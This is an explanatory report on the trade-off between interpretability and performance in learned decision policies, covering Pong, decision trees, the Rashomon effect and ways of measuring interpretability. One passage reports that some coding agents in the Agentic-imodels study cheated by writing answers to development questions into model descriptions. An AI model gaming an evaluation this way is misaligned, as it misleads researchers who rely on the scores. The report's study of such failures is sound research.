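# Interpretability versus performance in learned decision policies

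## What is an interpretable decision policy?

A decision policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A thermostat follows one, and so does a doctor who prescribes by a published guideline. In machine learning, the rule is learned from data or by trial and error. It is usually a deep neural network, whose behaviour depends on hundreds of thousands of numbers or more that have no plain meaning individually. An interpretable policy is one that a person can understand. Its inputs represent things the person knows, and its form, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules, is simple enough to read. People who can read a policy may be able to inspect it and find and correct its errors, which researchers call oversight. The long-standing worry is that interpretable policies perform worse.

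### Pong as a decision problem

The video game Pong is simple enough to show all the parts of a decision problem. In the Atari version, which the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page documents, the agent controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left. At each step the agent receives the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and picks one of six joystick actions, which in practice amount to moving up, moving down or staying still. The agent gains a point when it gets the ball past the opponent and loses one when it misses the ball. The first side to reach 21 wins, as 8bitmp3 explains in *Tutorial Policy Gradients Deep RL with Pong from Scratch*.

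OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of its tutorial on the subject, defines the standard terms. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is what the agent receives, which may be incomplete. For example, a single Pong frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, which in Pong is nearly always 0 and otherwise +1 or −1. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is its total reward, so a game of Pong has a return between −21 and 21. Many training methods instead use a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

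A Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Reinforcement learning learns a policy by trial and error. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play Pong using only the screen and the score. They shrank the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four frames so that the input captured motion. For each action, the network estimates the discounted return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards.

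The estimates start out random. The agent plays, mostly choosing the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one so that it keeps trying alternatives. After each step the training procedure compares the network's estimate with a slightly better-informed one: the reward that just arrived, plus γ times the best estimate for the next screen. It then adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap, and it repeats this over millions of stored steps drawn in random order. After ten million frames the network averaged 20 points on Pong, against −3 for an expert human player and −20.4 for random moves. (Policy-gradient methods, the kind in 8bitmp3's tutorial, skip the estimates and directly raise the probability of actions that preceded good returns.)

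The network is an unconstrained learner. It is not told what a ball is, and it can build any internal representation of the pixels that helps it score. The same procedure worked on other Atari games, although, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on one game could not play another well. The lack of constraints also makes the network opaque. The layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give imply about 680,000 adjustable weights, and none of them is labelled "ball" or "paddle".

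### What goes in, and what form the rule takes

When people call a policy "interpretable", they often conflate two design choices, the policy's input and its form. The input may be raw pixels or readable features, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball.

An interpretable policy needs both a readable input and a readable form, and the two are chosen independently. A neural network can take readable features as input, but a person still can't follow how it turns them into a decision. If a decision tree takes pixels as input, a person can follow each step, such as "is pixel 9,412 brighter than 0.4?", without being able to make sense of the tree as a whole.

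Input alone can determine whether a method learns a game. Mnih and colleagues list Pong results for an older technique that evolves neural networks. It scored 19 when given the locations and types of objects from a hand-built detector, and −16 when given a version of the screen split into colour channels. The policy was a neural network in both cases. Each score comes from a single best episode, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is very large. The gap also partly reflects the limits of the older technique, since deep learning later reached 20 from pixels without the detector.

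The most common readable input in work on games is an object list, which describes the screen as named objects with positions and speeds instead of pixels. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, with five numbers: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. Such a list has to be extracted from the screen. One approach is a concept bottleneck, a design in which the system first predicts named concepts and then acts on those alone.

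The forms that matter most are these.

| Form | How it picks an action |
|---|---|
| Neural network | Passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, then takes the action with the best output |
| Linear formula | Computes one weighted sum of the inputs per action and takes the largest |
| Decision tree | Asks a series of yes/no questions, each about one feature, until it reaches an action |
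| Tree with weighted sums ("oblique" tree) | Does the same, but each question may combine several features |
| Rule list | Goes down a list of conditions and acts on the first that holds |
| Program | Runs short code, which may include tests, arithmetic and loops |

A linear formula can be transparent enough to check by hand. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give one for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy scores each action using the car's position *p* and velocity *v*, then takes the action with the highest score. The score for pushing left is 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575, the score for pushing right is −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054, and a similar sum covers coasting. Suppose the car is near the bottom, at *p* = −0.5.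 If it is drifting right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22 for left and 0.52 for right, so the policy pushes right. If it is drifting left at the same speed, they are 0.40 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. Coasting scores lowest in both cases. Near the valley floor, then, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

For Pong, a tree of three lines already describes a sensible way to play. Heights here are in pixels from the top of the screen, so a larger number means lower down:

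```
if paddle_y - ball_y > 5:      move up
elif paddle_y - ball_y < -5:   move down
else:                          stay
```

Learned trees look much like this, but with more conditions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports a Pong program with six conditional tests, several of which use the same difference between paddle and ball. The program scored 15.5.

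The three-line tree also shows that the choice of input features affects the form of a policy. Each question subtracts one coordinate from another, so over raw coordinates this is an oblique tree. If "distance from paddle to ball" is added as a feature, the tree becomes an ordinary one with one feature per question. Engineering the features can therefore simplify the form, but it can also make the features themselves unreadable. Linear models run this risk because, as Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, they often need heavily engineered inputs to rival neural networks.

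*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) includes 88 works that build interpretable policies or readable substitutes for opaque ones. Decision trees are the most common form, used in 27 of these works, and equations are the least common, used in six.

### Interpretable by construction, or explained afterwards

Another way to make a policy understandable is to explain the neural network after training, without changing it. A common tool is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most alter the network's output. Other methods train a second model to generate text explaining the policy's choices.

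The advantage of this approach is that the network keeps all of its performance. Lipton adds that explanations of this kind can be useful even when they reveal nothing about the mechanism, and that they are the only kind people can give of their own decisions. But an explanation that doesn't reflect the mechanism is a serious problem for oversight. A saliency map applies to only one input, and moving a single pixel may change the map a great deal. It shows where the network is sensitive, but not what the network does with the information. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports Pong agents whose maps looked sensible although the agents were relying on the wrong object. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review of open problems, repeats the advice that saliency maps of such agents are good for exploring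 but should not serve as explanations.

Verbal explanations can misdescribe a policy. Lipton discusses a system that learned to describe a game-playing agent's strategy by imitating explanations from human players. Because training rewarded it for sounding like those players, it could be rewarded for a description that was false of the agent.

In a policy that is interpretable by construction, the text a person reads is what chooses the actions, so there is no separate explanation that could be false. The policy may still be bad, and the reader may still misunderstand it. Distillation trains a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate a neural network that already performs well. The tree is an interpretable policy if it replaces the network, but it is an after-the-fact explanation if the network keeps choosing the moves. That explanation is wrong wherever the tree and the network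 disagree. In a game of 2,000 decisions, a tree that matched 95% of the network's moves would misdescribe about 100 of them, and those could be the moves that decide the game.

### Simulatability

A policy is simulatable, in Lipton's sense, if a person can take the policy and its inputs and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton distinguishes between the size of the whole model and the amount of work needed to compute a single output.

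Even for a simple rule, a decision tree can be large while each decision takes only a few steps to follow. If the three-line Pong rule is rewritten as a tree that can test only one raw coordinate at a time, on a playing field 160 pixels high, the tree has to sort the ball's height into bands. Sixteen bands of 10 pixels take 15 tests, and comparing the paddle with two thresholds inside each band takes another 32. The full tree has 47 tests and 48 possible endings, but working out one move takes at most six tests, four to find the band and two for the paddle.

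Bastani and colleagues' learned trees for Pong have fewer than 1,000 nodes and play perfectly from an object-level description of the game. A tree near that limit has about 500 tests and 500 endings. If it is well balanced, choosing a move takes only around nine comparisons, but reading the whole tree means going through all the tests and remembering how they nest. A tiny neural network with five inputs, four hidden units and three outputs has only 39 numbers. Choosing a move takes 32 multiplications, which is more work than nine comparisons, but there is far less to read. In this sense, as Lipton says, deep trees, unwieldy rule lists and linear models with very many inputs may be less transparent than compact networks.

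The comparison makes the network look somewhat more interpretable than it is. Its 39 numbers are quick to read but hard to understand, because nearly all of them affect every action, whereas each test in a tree affects only its own branch. Lipton treats being able to understand a model's parts as a separate property, decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own. A large tree over readable features can be decomposable even when nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example. Its tree for balancing a pole on a cart reduces to four paths, but its tree for the harder task of swinging the pole up first may, according to the paper, be too large to interpret exactly, though a person can still understand parts of it.

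There is no agreed threshold at which a policy stops being simulatable. "Reasonable time" is subjective, and in practice researchers set a cap, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does by limiting the depth of its trees. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "simulatability" differently, to mean how far an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs, which is a test of explanations more than of models. This report uses Lipton's meaning.

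### Where researchers test policies

Most of the experiments take place in a few standard environments:

- Classic control covers small physics problems such as CartPole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and observes four numbers.
- MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robots such as Hopper and HalfCheetah, whose policies output continuous forces and do not choose from a menu of moves.
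- Atari games from pixels give the agent the screen alone, as in the work of Mnih and colleagues.
- Atari games from object lists are the same games, with software that reads objects' coordinates out of the console's memory; the underwater shooter Seaquest yields 172 numbers.

People can readily understand the four numbers that describe CartPole's state, so the main obstacle to interpreting a CartPole policy is its form. In an Atari game, someone must first choose which objects and properties to list as inputs, and the policy cannot react to anything missing from that list.

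Three questions remain. Can interpretable policies collect as much return as unconstrained learners? How much do the chosen features limit what any policy built on them can achieve? Are people better at overseeing a machine when both work from the same features?

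## Must an interpretable policy perform worse?

The best interpretable policy cannot outperform the best policy overall, because interpretable policies are a subset of all policies. It performs equally well if the best policy overall is interpretable, and worse otherwise.

The argument assumes that the unconstrained learner has access to all the information in the readable features. *Pando* (2026), a paper on testing interpretability methods, proves a corresponding result for yes/no predictions. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable accuracy, because a predictor can ignore it, and it adds nothing if it is irrelevant once the other information is known. The assumption sometimes fails. For example, a list of objects and their speeds contains information that a single frame of pixels does not, so a policy that uses the list may outperform every policy that uses only single frames.

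Even where the condition holds, the argument concerns the best possible policies, which training often fails to find. It therefore gives no reason to expect a trained network to outperform a trained tree.

### Feature loss, form loss and search loss

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. Let J_all be the highest return of any policy over the raw observations. Let J_feat be the highest return of any policy, whatever its form, that uses only the readable features. Let J_form be the highest return of any policy over those features that also has the allowed form, say a tree with at most ten tests. If training produces an interpretable policy π, the return it misses has three parts:

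```
J_all − J(π) =  (J_all − J_feat)     feature loss
              + (J_feat − J_form)    form loss
              + (J_form − J(π))      search loss
```

Feature loss is the return lost because the readable features omit or merge information the task needs. Form loss is the additional return lost by restricting the policy's form. Search loss is the further return lost because training does not find the best policy of the allowed form.

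A neural network N trained on the raw observations has a search loss too, J_all − J(N). (A network of fixed size also has a little form loss, which this formula counts as search loss.) An experiment that compares the two policies therefore measures

```
J(N) − J(π) = feature loss + form loss + search loss of π − search loss of N
```

and the interpretable policy wins whenever the network's search loss exceeds the other three terms together.

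Suppose an agent observes three yes/no facts, A, B and C, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The agent must either act or hold back. It should act when exactly one of A and B holds, and also when all three facts hold. Its score is the fraction of cases it gets right. Acting is right in five of the eight cases, so a policy that always acts scores 0.625.

| What the policy may use | Score | Loss |
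|---|---|---|
| All three facts, any form | 1.0 | None |
| Only A and B, any form | 0.875 | Feature loss 0.125 |
| All three facts, one test | 0.625 | Form loss 0.375 |
| All three facts, two tests, best tree | 0.875 | Form loss 0.125 |
| All three facts, two tests, short-sighted learner | 0.625 | Form loss 0.125, search loss 0.25 |

Without C, the agent cannot distinguish the two cases in which A and B both hold, so it gets one of them wrong. *Pando* also gives an upper limit on what extra information can add, namely the average amount by which that information shifts the probability of the right answer. Here C shifts that probability by a half in a quarter of the cases, so the limit is exactly 0.125.

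A single test doesn't help. Whichever fact the agent checks, acting is right in two of the four cases on one side and three of the four on the other, so the agent can still get at most five of the eight cases right. With two tests, the agent can follow the rule "act if A holds; otherwise act if B holds; otherwise hold back", which fails only when A and B hold without C. A tree that gets all eight right needs four tests.

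The short-sighted learner adds a test only if it raises accuracy immediately. No first test does, so the learner stops before trying a second, which would have raised accuracy. It scores the same as the best one-test tree, but improving on that tree requires people to accept a larger one, whereas the learner is already allowed a better tree and needs a better search to find it. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that using a tree was the problem in both cases.

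A network could in principle score 1.0 here, but if its training runs averaged 0.8, it would score lower than the two-test tree, because its search loss of 0.2 would exceed the tree's form loss of 0.125.

Search loss can appear even in tiny problems. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) built very simple tasks with known optimal trees and found that reinforcement learning consistently failed to learn those trees. They illustrate the setting with a four-cell grid where one test is enough. If the agent is in the left column, it should go right, and otherwise it should go down. Feature loss and form loss are both zero on that grid, so any shortfall is search loss.

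### Breiman's dilemma

Statisticians argued about this trade-off in prediction before researchers took it up for policies. Breiman (2001) described two cultures of statistical modelling. One assumes a formula for how nature produces the data and estimates its coefficients, while the other treats nature as a black box and looks for whatever algorithm predicts best. Breiman favoured the second and accepted that its models would be harder to interpret, a trade-off he called the Occam dilemma: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

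Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests, which take a vote among many trees, on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all ten. The error rate was 6.2% for the forest and 17.1% for the tree on a set of handwritten digits, and 3.4% and 12.4% on a set of letters. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

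Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, where Rudin reports that simple classifiers often do about as well as deep networks and random forests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting those improved performance much more than changing the algorithm did.

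If data has "meaningful features", someone has already made the feature loss small. That is often a reasonable assumption for a table of medical or financial records, but for an agent that receives pixels, finding such features is much of the problem. Rudin's evidence therefore bears mostly on form loss and search loss.

Breiman grew the single trees with CART, a method from 1984 that chooses splits one at a time and then prunes. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin objects that Breiman confused CART's trees with decision trees in general. A better tree may have existed that CART could not find. In the three-fact example, CART's usual measure rates A, B and C as equally good first questions. If CART starts with C, a tree with two questions per case scores only 0.625.

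The alternative is to score whole models. Rudin proposes minimising the fraction of training cases a model gets wrong plus λ times the model's size, where λ is the accuracy one would give up to remove one term. With λ = 0.1 and size counted in tests, the two-test tree scores 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.325. Always acting scores 0.375 and the perfect four-test tree scores 0.4, so the two-test tree, which the short-sighted learner missed, has the lowest score and is chosen. Such problems are computationally hard in general, but Rudin reports that current methods find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. *SPOT* (2025) applies a similar search to policies, using branch and bound to rule out whole groups of candidate trees without trying each one.

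Breiman's comparison therefore overstates form loss by an unknown amount, though search loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The letters data, for example, has 26 classes, so a tree needs at least 26 leaves to be able to predict every letter, however well the search works.

### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Better search helps only if a good simple model exists. The main argument that such a model often exists starts from the Rashomon effect, Breiman's observation that many different models often have nearly the same error. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a regression, and many of the resulting formulas usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. If there are that many good models, some of them may be simple.

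Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose training loss is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that this set occupies. Suppose the simple models were a random sample from a class of 100,000 models with a Rashomon ratio of 1%. Then 526 simple models would be enough to give a 99% chance that the best of them performs close to the best model in the whole class, up to an allowance for limited data. If the ratio were 0.1%, it would take 5,156 simple models.

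Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. Their more realistic theorem replaces the random-sample assumption with two others: a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss, and every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it. If the data are also independent draws from one distribution, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. They concede that most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice.

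The argument depends heavily on the requirement that simple models lie close to the good ones. Of the 256 possible policies over the three facts, nine score at least 0.875: the perfect policy and the eight policies with one mistake each. The two-test tree is among the nine. If the task is changed so that the agent should act when an odd number of facts hold, nine policies still score at least 0.875. But every tree that tests at most two facts before deciding now scores exactly 0.5, because changing an unchecked fact always changes the correct answer. The Rashomon ratio is the same in both tasks, but only the first has a good small tree.

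Results in practice are more encouraging. Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public data sets. On all 52, added complexity reduced the lowest error at first but then made little further difference, while the share of near-optimal models shrank.

Rudin's 2025 essay attributes the abundance of good models to noise. When outcomes are partly random, complex models overfit, so analysts move to simpler classes of model, in which a larger share perform about equally well. Rudin concedes that neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the input determines the right answer (a picture of a chair always shows a chair). Breiman's results fit this account only partly. Error rates were high on the diabetes data, and the single tree (25.3%) did almost as well as the forest (24.2%), while the gaps for letters and digits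 were much wider. But error rates were also high on a small set of glass samples, and there the tree did clearly worse than the forest (30.4% against 22.0%).

The essay also cites a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac. On one of the company's data sets, a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this case an exception, but Rudin considers it typical. For noisy tabular data, Rudin has the stronger argument.

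Policies are a harder case, partly because their data are not independent. Each action affects which situations the agent meets next, and a small mistake can lead to states where the policy performs much worse. Many games also fall on the noise-free side of Rudin's distinction, since the state largely determines which actions are best. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) finds a version of the Rashomon effect among policies. Its policies, all trained to imitate the same expert data, behave identically but differ internally. This shows that many equivalent policies exist, but not that any of them is simple.

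### Mazes, where a tree can be optimal

Several actions are often equally good, so a task may have many optimal policies, some with much shorter descriptions than others. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) reports optimal policies that fit in a tree of depth 2 where the policy computed by Storm, a tool for analysing Markov decision processes, does not fit even in depth 5. In another of the paper's examples, however, the smallest tree for the optimal policy has depth 4, and a tree of depth 2 can represent only a suboptimal policy. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) deliberately gives up some optimality for a tree that is easier to explain.

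Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, use ties to prove that a family of mazes has optimal trees of limited depth. The agent moves on a d-dimensional grid among k box-shaped obstacles whose sides run parallel to the axes, and it must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Every such maze has an optimal policy that is a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2^d), with a linear function of the agent's position at each node. The O(…) means that the depth grows no faster than a constant multiple of log k + 2^d. In two dimensions, doubling the number of obstacles therefore raises the limit on questions per decision by only a fixed number.

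The proof for two dimensions goes as follows:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. There are at most 2k + 1 lines in each direction. Call the points where they cross "corners".
2. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely clear or completely blocked. Inside a clear rectangle the agent can walk to any point without an obstruction.
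3. Going right and then up costs the same as going up and then right. This freedom makes it possible to reroute an optimal path so that it leaves each rectangle at a corner, without lengthening it.
4. The infinite maze therefore reduces to a finite network of corners, and a standard shortest-path algorithm gives each corner's distance to the goal.
5. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones, which takes about log k questions each time. It then compares the rectangle's corners, at most four, by adding the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Each comparison is a single linear test.

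In d dimensions a box has up to 2^d corners, which accounts for the other term in the bound.

The assumptions are strong. The agent's coordinates are the input, so there is no feature loss, and the algorithm knows the maze in advance, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error. Moves are deterministic, although the result also holds under one type of noise, a fixed chance that the agent stays where it is.

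Kohler and colleagues, whose study supplied the MountainCar formula, also object that a policy is not necessarily readable just because it is a tree. The theorem limits the tree's depth, which is the most tests any one decision can require, but not its total size. With ten obstacles in two dimensions, choosing a move takes about 13 tests. But the 21 lines in each direction create 484 regions, and the full tree can have more than 3,000 tests. In ten dimensions, a single box can have 1,024 corners to compare.

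The objection applies more to the tree than to the policy. The policy is to go to the corner of the current rectangle that gives the shortest total distance to the goal. A short program with a table of 441 corner distances would make the same moves and be much easier to read than the tree.

### When every simplification costs something

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018), however, proves that under its assumptions, every simple rule is worse than some more complex rule in both fairness and performance.

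Their model describes choosing applicants, for example for a job or a loan. Each applicant has a list of yes/no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. The features alone determine an applicant's true value, but the groups differ in how often they have each combination of features. The higher the value a combination gives, the larger the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants who have it. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a small decision tree does. It scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average value and admits those with the highest scores first. At least one cell must mix applicants of different value, since otherwise the rule would simplify nothing.

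Efficiency is the average value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them from the disadvantaged group. The theorem is that for every simple rule there is another rule that does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both at one or more rates.

Suppose, for example, that half the applicants are disadvantaged, and that only people with both a high test score and a strong essay have a value near 1, while everyone else's is near 0. Among advantaged applicants, 90% have a high score and 80% have a strong essay. Among disadvantaged applicants, the figures are 10% and 20%. The two qualifications are independent within each group. A simple rule ranks everyone with a high score first. These high scorers make up half of all applicants, have an average value of about 0.74, and are 10% disadvantaged. Now suppose the rule is changed to put disadvantaged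 applicants with both qualifications, who make up 1% of all applicants, ahead of everyone else. If there is room for only that 1%, efficiency rises from about 0.74 to about 1 and equity rises from 10% to 100%. Neither measure gets worse at any other admission rate.

The improved rule works because it uses group membership, which the law forbids in some settings. Complexity alone does not produce the improvement. If the college ranked everyone by true value and admitted all who had both qualifications, only 2.7% of those admitted would be disadvantaged, a smaller share than under the simple rule.

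Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. Among high scorers, the average value is about 0.8 in the advantaged group and 0.2 in the disadvantaged group. A college that ignores essays and cares only about efficiency therefore gains by preferring advantaged applicants over disadvantaged applicants with the same score. If it read the essays, it would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group.

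This is a theorem about form loss. It doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be tiny, and it doesn't show that the better rule must be opaque. The improved rule above falls outside the paper's definition of "simple", but it takes three lines to write down.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result conflicts with the maze theorem because the two proofs make different assumptions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that no two combinations of features happen to have the same value and that no feature is redundant. Their rule must also rank applicants, and grouping applicants of different value together makes the ranking worse at some admission rate. A policy only has to choose an action, so it can treat thousands of states alike without performing worse if the same action is best in all of them, even when some are much closer to the goal than others.

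Form loss therefore depends on how complicated the boundaries are between the regions where different actions are best. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a version of this. Under its structural assumptions, the number of bits needed to describe an optimal policy is asymptotically the same as the number needed to describe its boundaries. In a maze of boxes, the boundaries are simple. For Go, chess and Atari games, Mansour and colleagues say it is unknown how much performance an interpretable policy must give up, because a good one may exist that nobody has found.

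## How is the trade-off measured?

Return is easy to measure by running the policy for many episodes, often 100, and averaging the totals. The average can be noisy, but more episodes make it more precise. Choosing what to compare it with is harder. Papers often give a simple policy's return as a percentage of the return of the network it imitates, so the figure depends on how good the network was. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled networks for three games into trees and formulas. One of their networks for Ms. Pac-Man repeated a single action whatever happened, so a tree with no tests matched it perfectly. On LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft softly, one linear formula scored 198.4% of its network's return.

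Interpretability has no such score because it depends on who is reading the policy and why. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when the formal score leaves out something they care about, such as ethics or legality, so it would be surprising if another formal score captured it fully. Researchers therefore rely on stand-ins, quantities they can compute and expect to track a person's understanding.

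### Counting nodes

Size is the most common proxy for interpretability. Bastani and colleagues plot return against the number of nodes in a decision tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count leaves, the nodes where a tree outputs an action. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling problems, caps their depth at 4 because large programs are hard to understand.

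Counting a policy's parts, such as leaves or nodes, works reasonably well for comparing policies that have the same form and use the same features. A tree with 30 leaves is almost always easier to read than a tree with 1,000. Counting also guards against calling a policy interpretable merely because it is a tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a network that scored nearly as well as the network (4,014 against 4,189), but the tree had 9,757 nodes. Counts can't be compared across forms, because understanding one weight in a network differs from understanding one test in a tree.

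A count also doesn't reflect what the features mean. Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man tree first tests whether F13 is at most 0.81. F13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and it has no known meaning. A tree of the same shape that tested the distance to the nearest ghost would have the same count. Ringer and Tokic accept that people may find a larger tree with clearer attributes more readable than a smaller one.

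Papers sometimes show a different tree from the one they evaluated. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut to a depth of three for legibility, but the returns they report come from the full trees.

### Timing a verifier

Verification means proving that a policy has some property for every input in a given range. If a computer can answer such questions quickly, the policy may be easier to understand. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turned this idea into theorems about models that give yes/no answers from yes/no features. They asked how the work of answering a question grows with the size of the model:

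| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear formulas | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features reverse this decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k features settle this decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still |
| With some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

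"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for an NP-complete problem, and #P-complete counting problems are thought to be even harder. The questions themselves are simple. Take the rule "act if A holds; otherwise act if B holds; otherwise hold back", which ignores a third condition, C, and a case where only A holds. Changing A reverses the decision, and knowing A is enough to settle it. If A is known not to hold and B and C are unknown, two of the four combinations of B and C lead to acting.

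Neural networks rank worst or tied for worst on all three questions, which matches common opinion. Whether trees or linear formulas rank higher depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one.

Verification time can distinguish between policies with the same return. Bastani and colleagues compared two Pong trees that both scored a perfect 21, timing how long it took to check whether small changes to an observation would alter the action. The check took under 3 seconds for their tree and 36 to 40 seconds for a tree trained by another method. But a solver can check a tree that no person could understand. Kohler and colleagues also object to comparing times between trees and networks, because the two need different verification software, which may account for some of the difference.

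### Asking a language model

A language model can stand in for a human reader when researchers measure a program's interpretability. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) asked GPT-4 to explain a program without programming jargon. A second copy of the model tried to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, and a third checked the explanation for jargon. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, taking the best of five attempts.

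The score was 1.0 on ten ordinary C programs and 0 on ten deliberately unreadable programs for the same problems. The harder test used 20 policies for the strategy game MicroRTS. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time. When Bashir and colleagues padded the originals with useless lines, the figure fell to 87% with 10 lines and 73% with 23. A different policy picked at random from the same collection also matched 73% of actions, so the last result is effectively no better than chance. The score therefore responds to clutter, but it is less clear whether it responds to the things that confuse people. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more or less knowledge than the intended reader, and they advise against using the score as a training target.

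Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, tried something close to that with models that predict numbers from tables, rather than policies. They gave a language model only the printed description of a predictive model and asked it questions, such as what the predictive model outputs for a given input or which input would produce a given output. The predictive model's score is the share of questions the language model answers correctly. They wrote 200 such questions and had coding agents invent new models that would both predict and score well. On the questions held back for the final test, the best predictor among existing models scored 17%, and ordinary linear regression scored 69%. One invented model scored 71% and predicted nearly as well as the best predictor.

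Some of the agents cheated by writing answers to the development questions into the printed descriptions, which weakens the evidence for an escape from the trade-off. Even the 71% model prints a simplified equation but uses a more exact predictor to make its predictions, so its readers understand only an approximation of the model. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects human understanding.

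A language model may also answer correctly without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this on text classifiers. The classifier got half the test cases wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Language models given the task and the class names, but no examples or explanation, scored above 0.7 on several data sets. When neutral labels replaced the class names, the best-scoring "explanation" simply revealed which label stood for which class. Policies could easily be affected too. A language model that knows how to play Pong could predict most of a sensible policy's moves without reading the policy.

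### Asking people

User studies measure understanding directly, though what they measure depends on the questions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves when one variable changes. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man, along with four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded accuracy and time, then asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5.

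Following a tree in this way mostly tests careful comparison. Because the features have no meaning, a participant could answer all four questions correctly without learning anything about how the policy plays Ms. Pac-Man. A trust rating measures confidence, which can be misplaced. User studies are also too slow and expensive to run on thousands of policies, and their results apply to particular readers doing a particular task.

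### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues wanted a measure they could apply on that scale and to any form of policy. They distilled neural networks that others had trained into 15 classes of small policy: linear formulas, ordinary trees and oblique trees in five sizes each (4 to 128 nodes), and networks in four sizes, the largest with two layers of 16 units. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four MuJoCo robots and four Atari games represented as lists of objects. This produced roughly 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for classic control and only about 400 for Atari.

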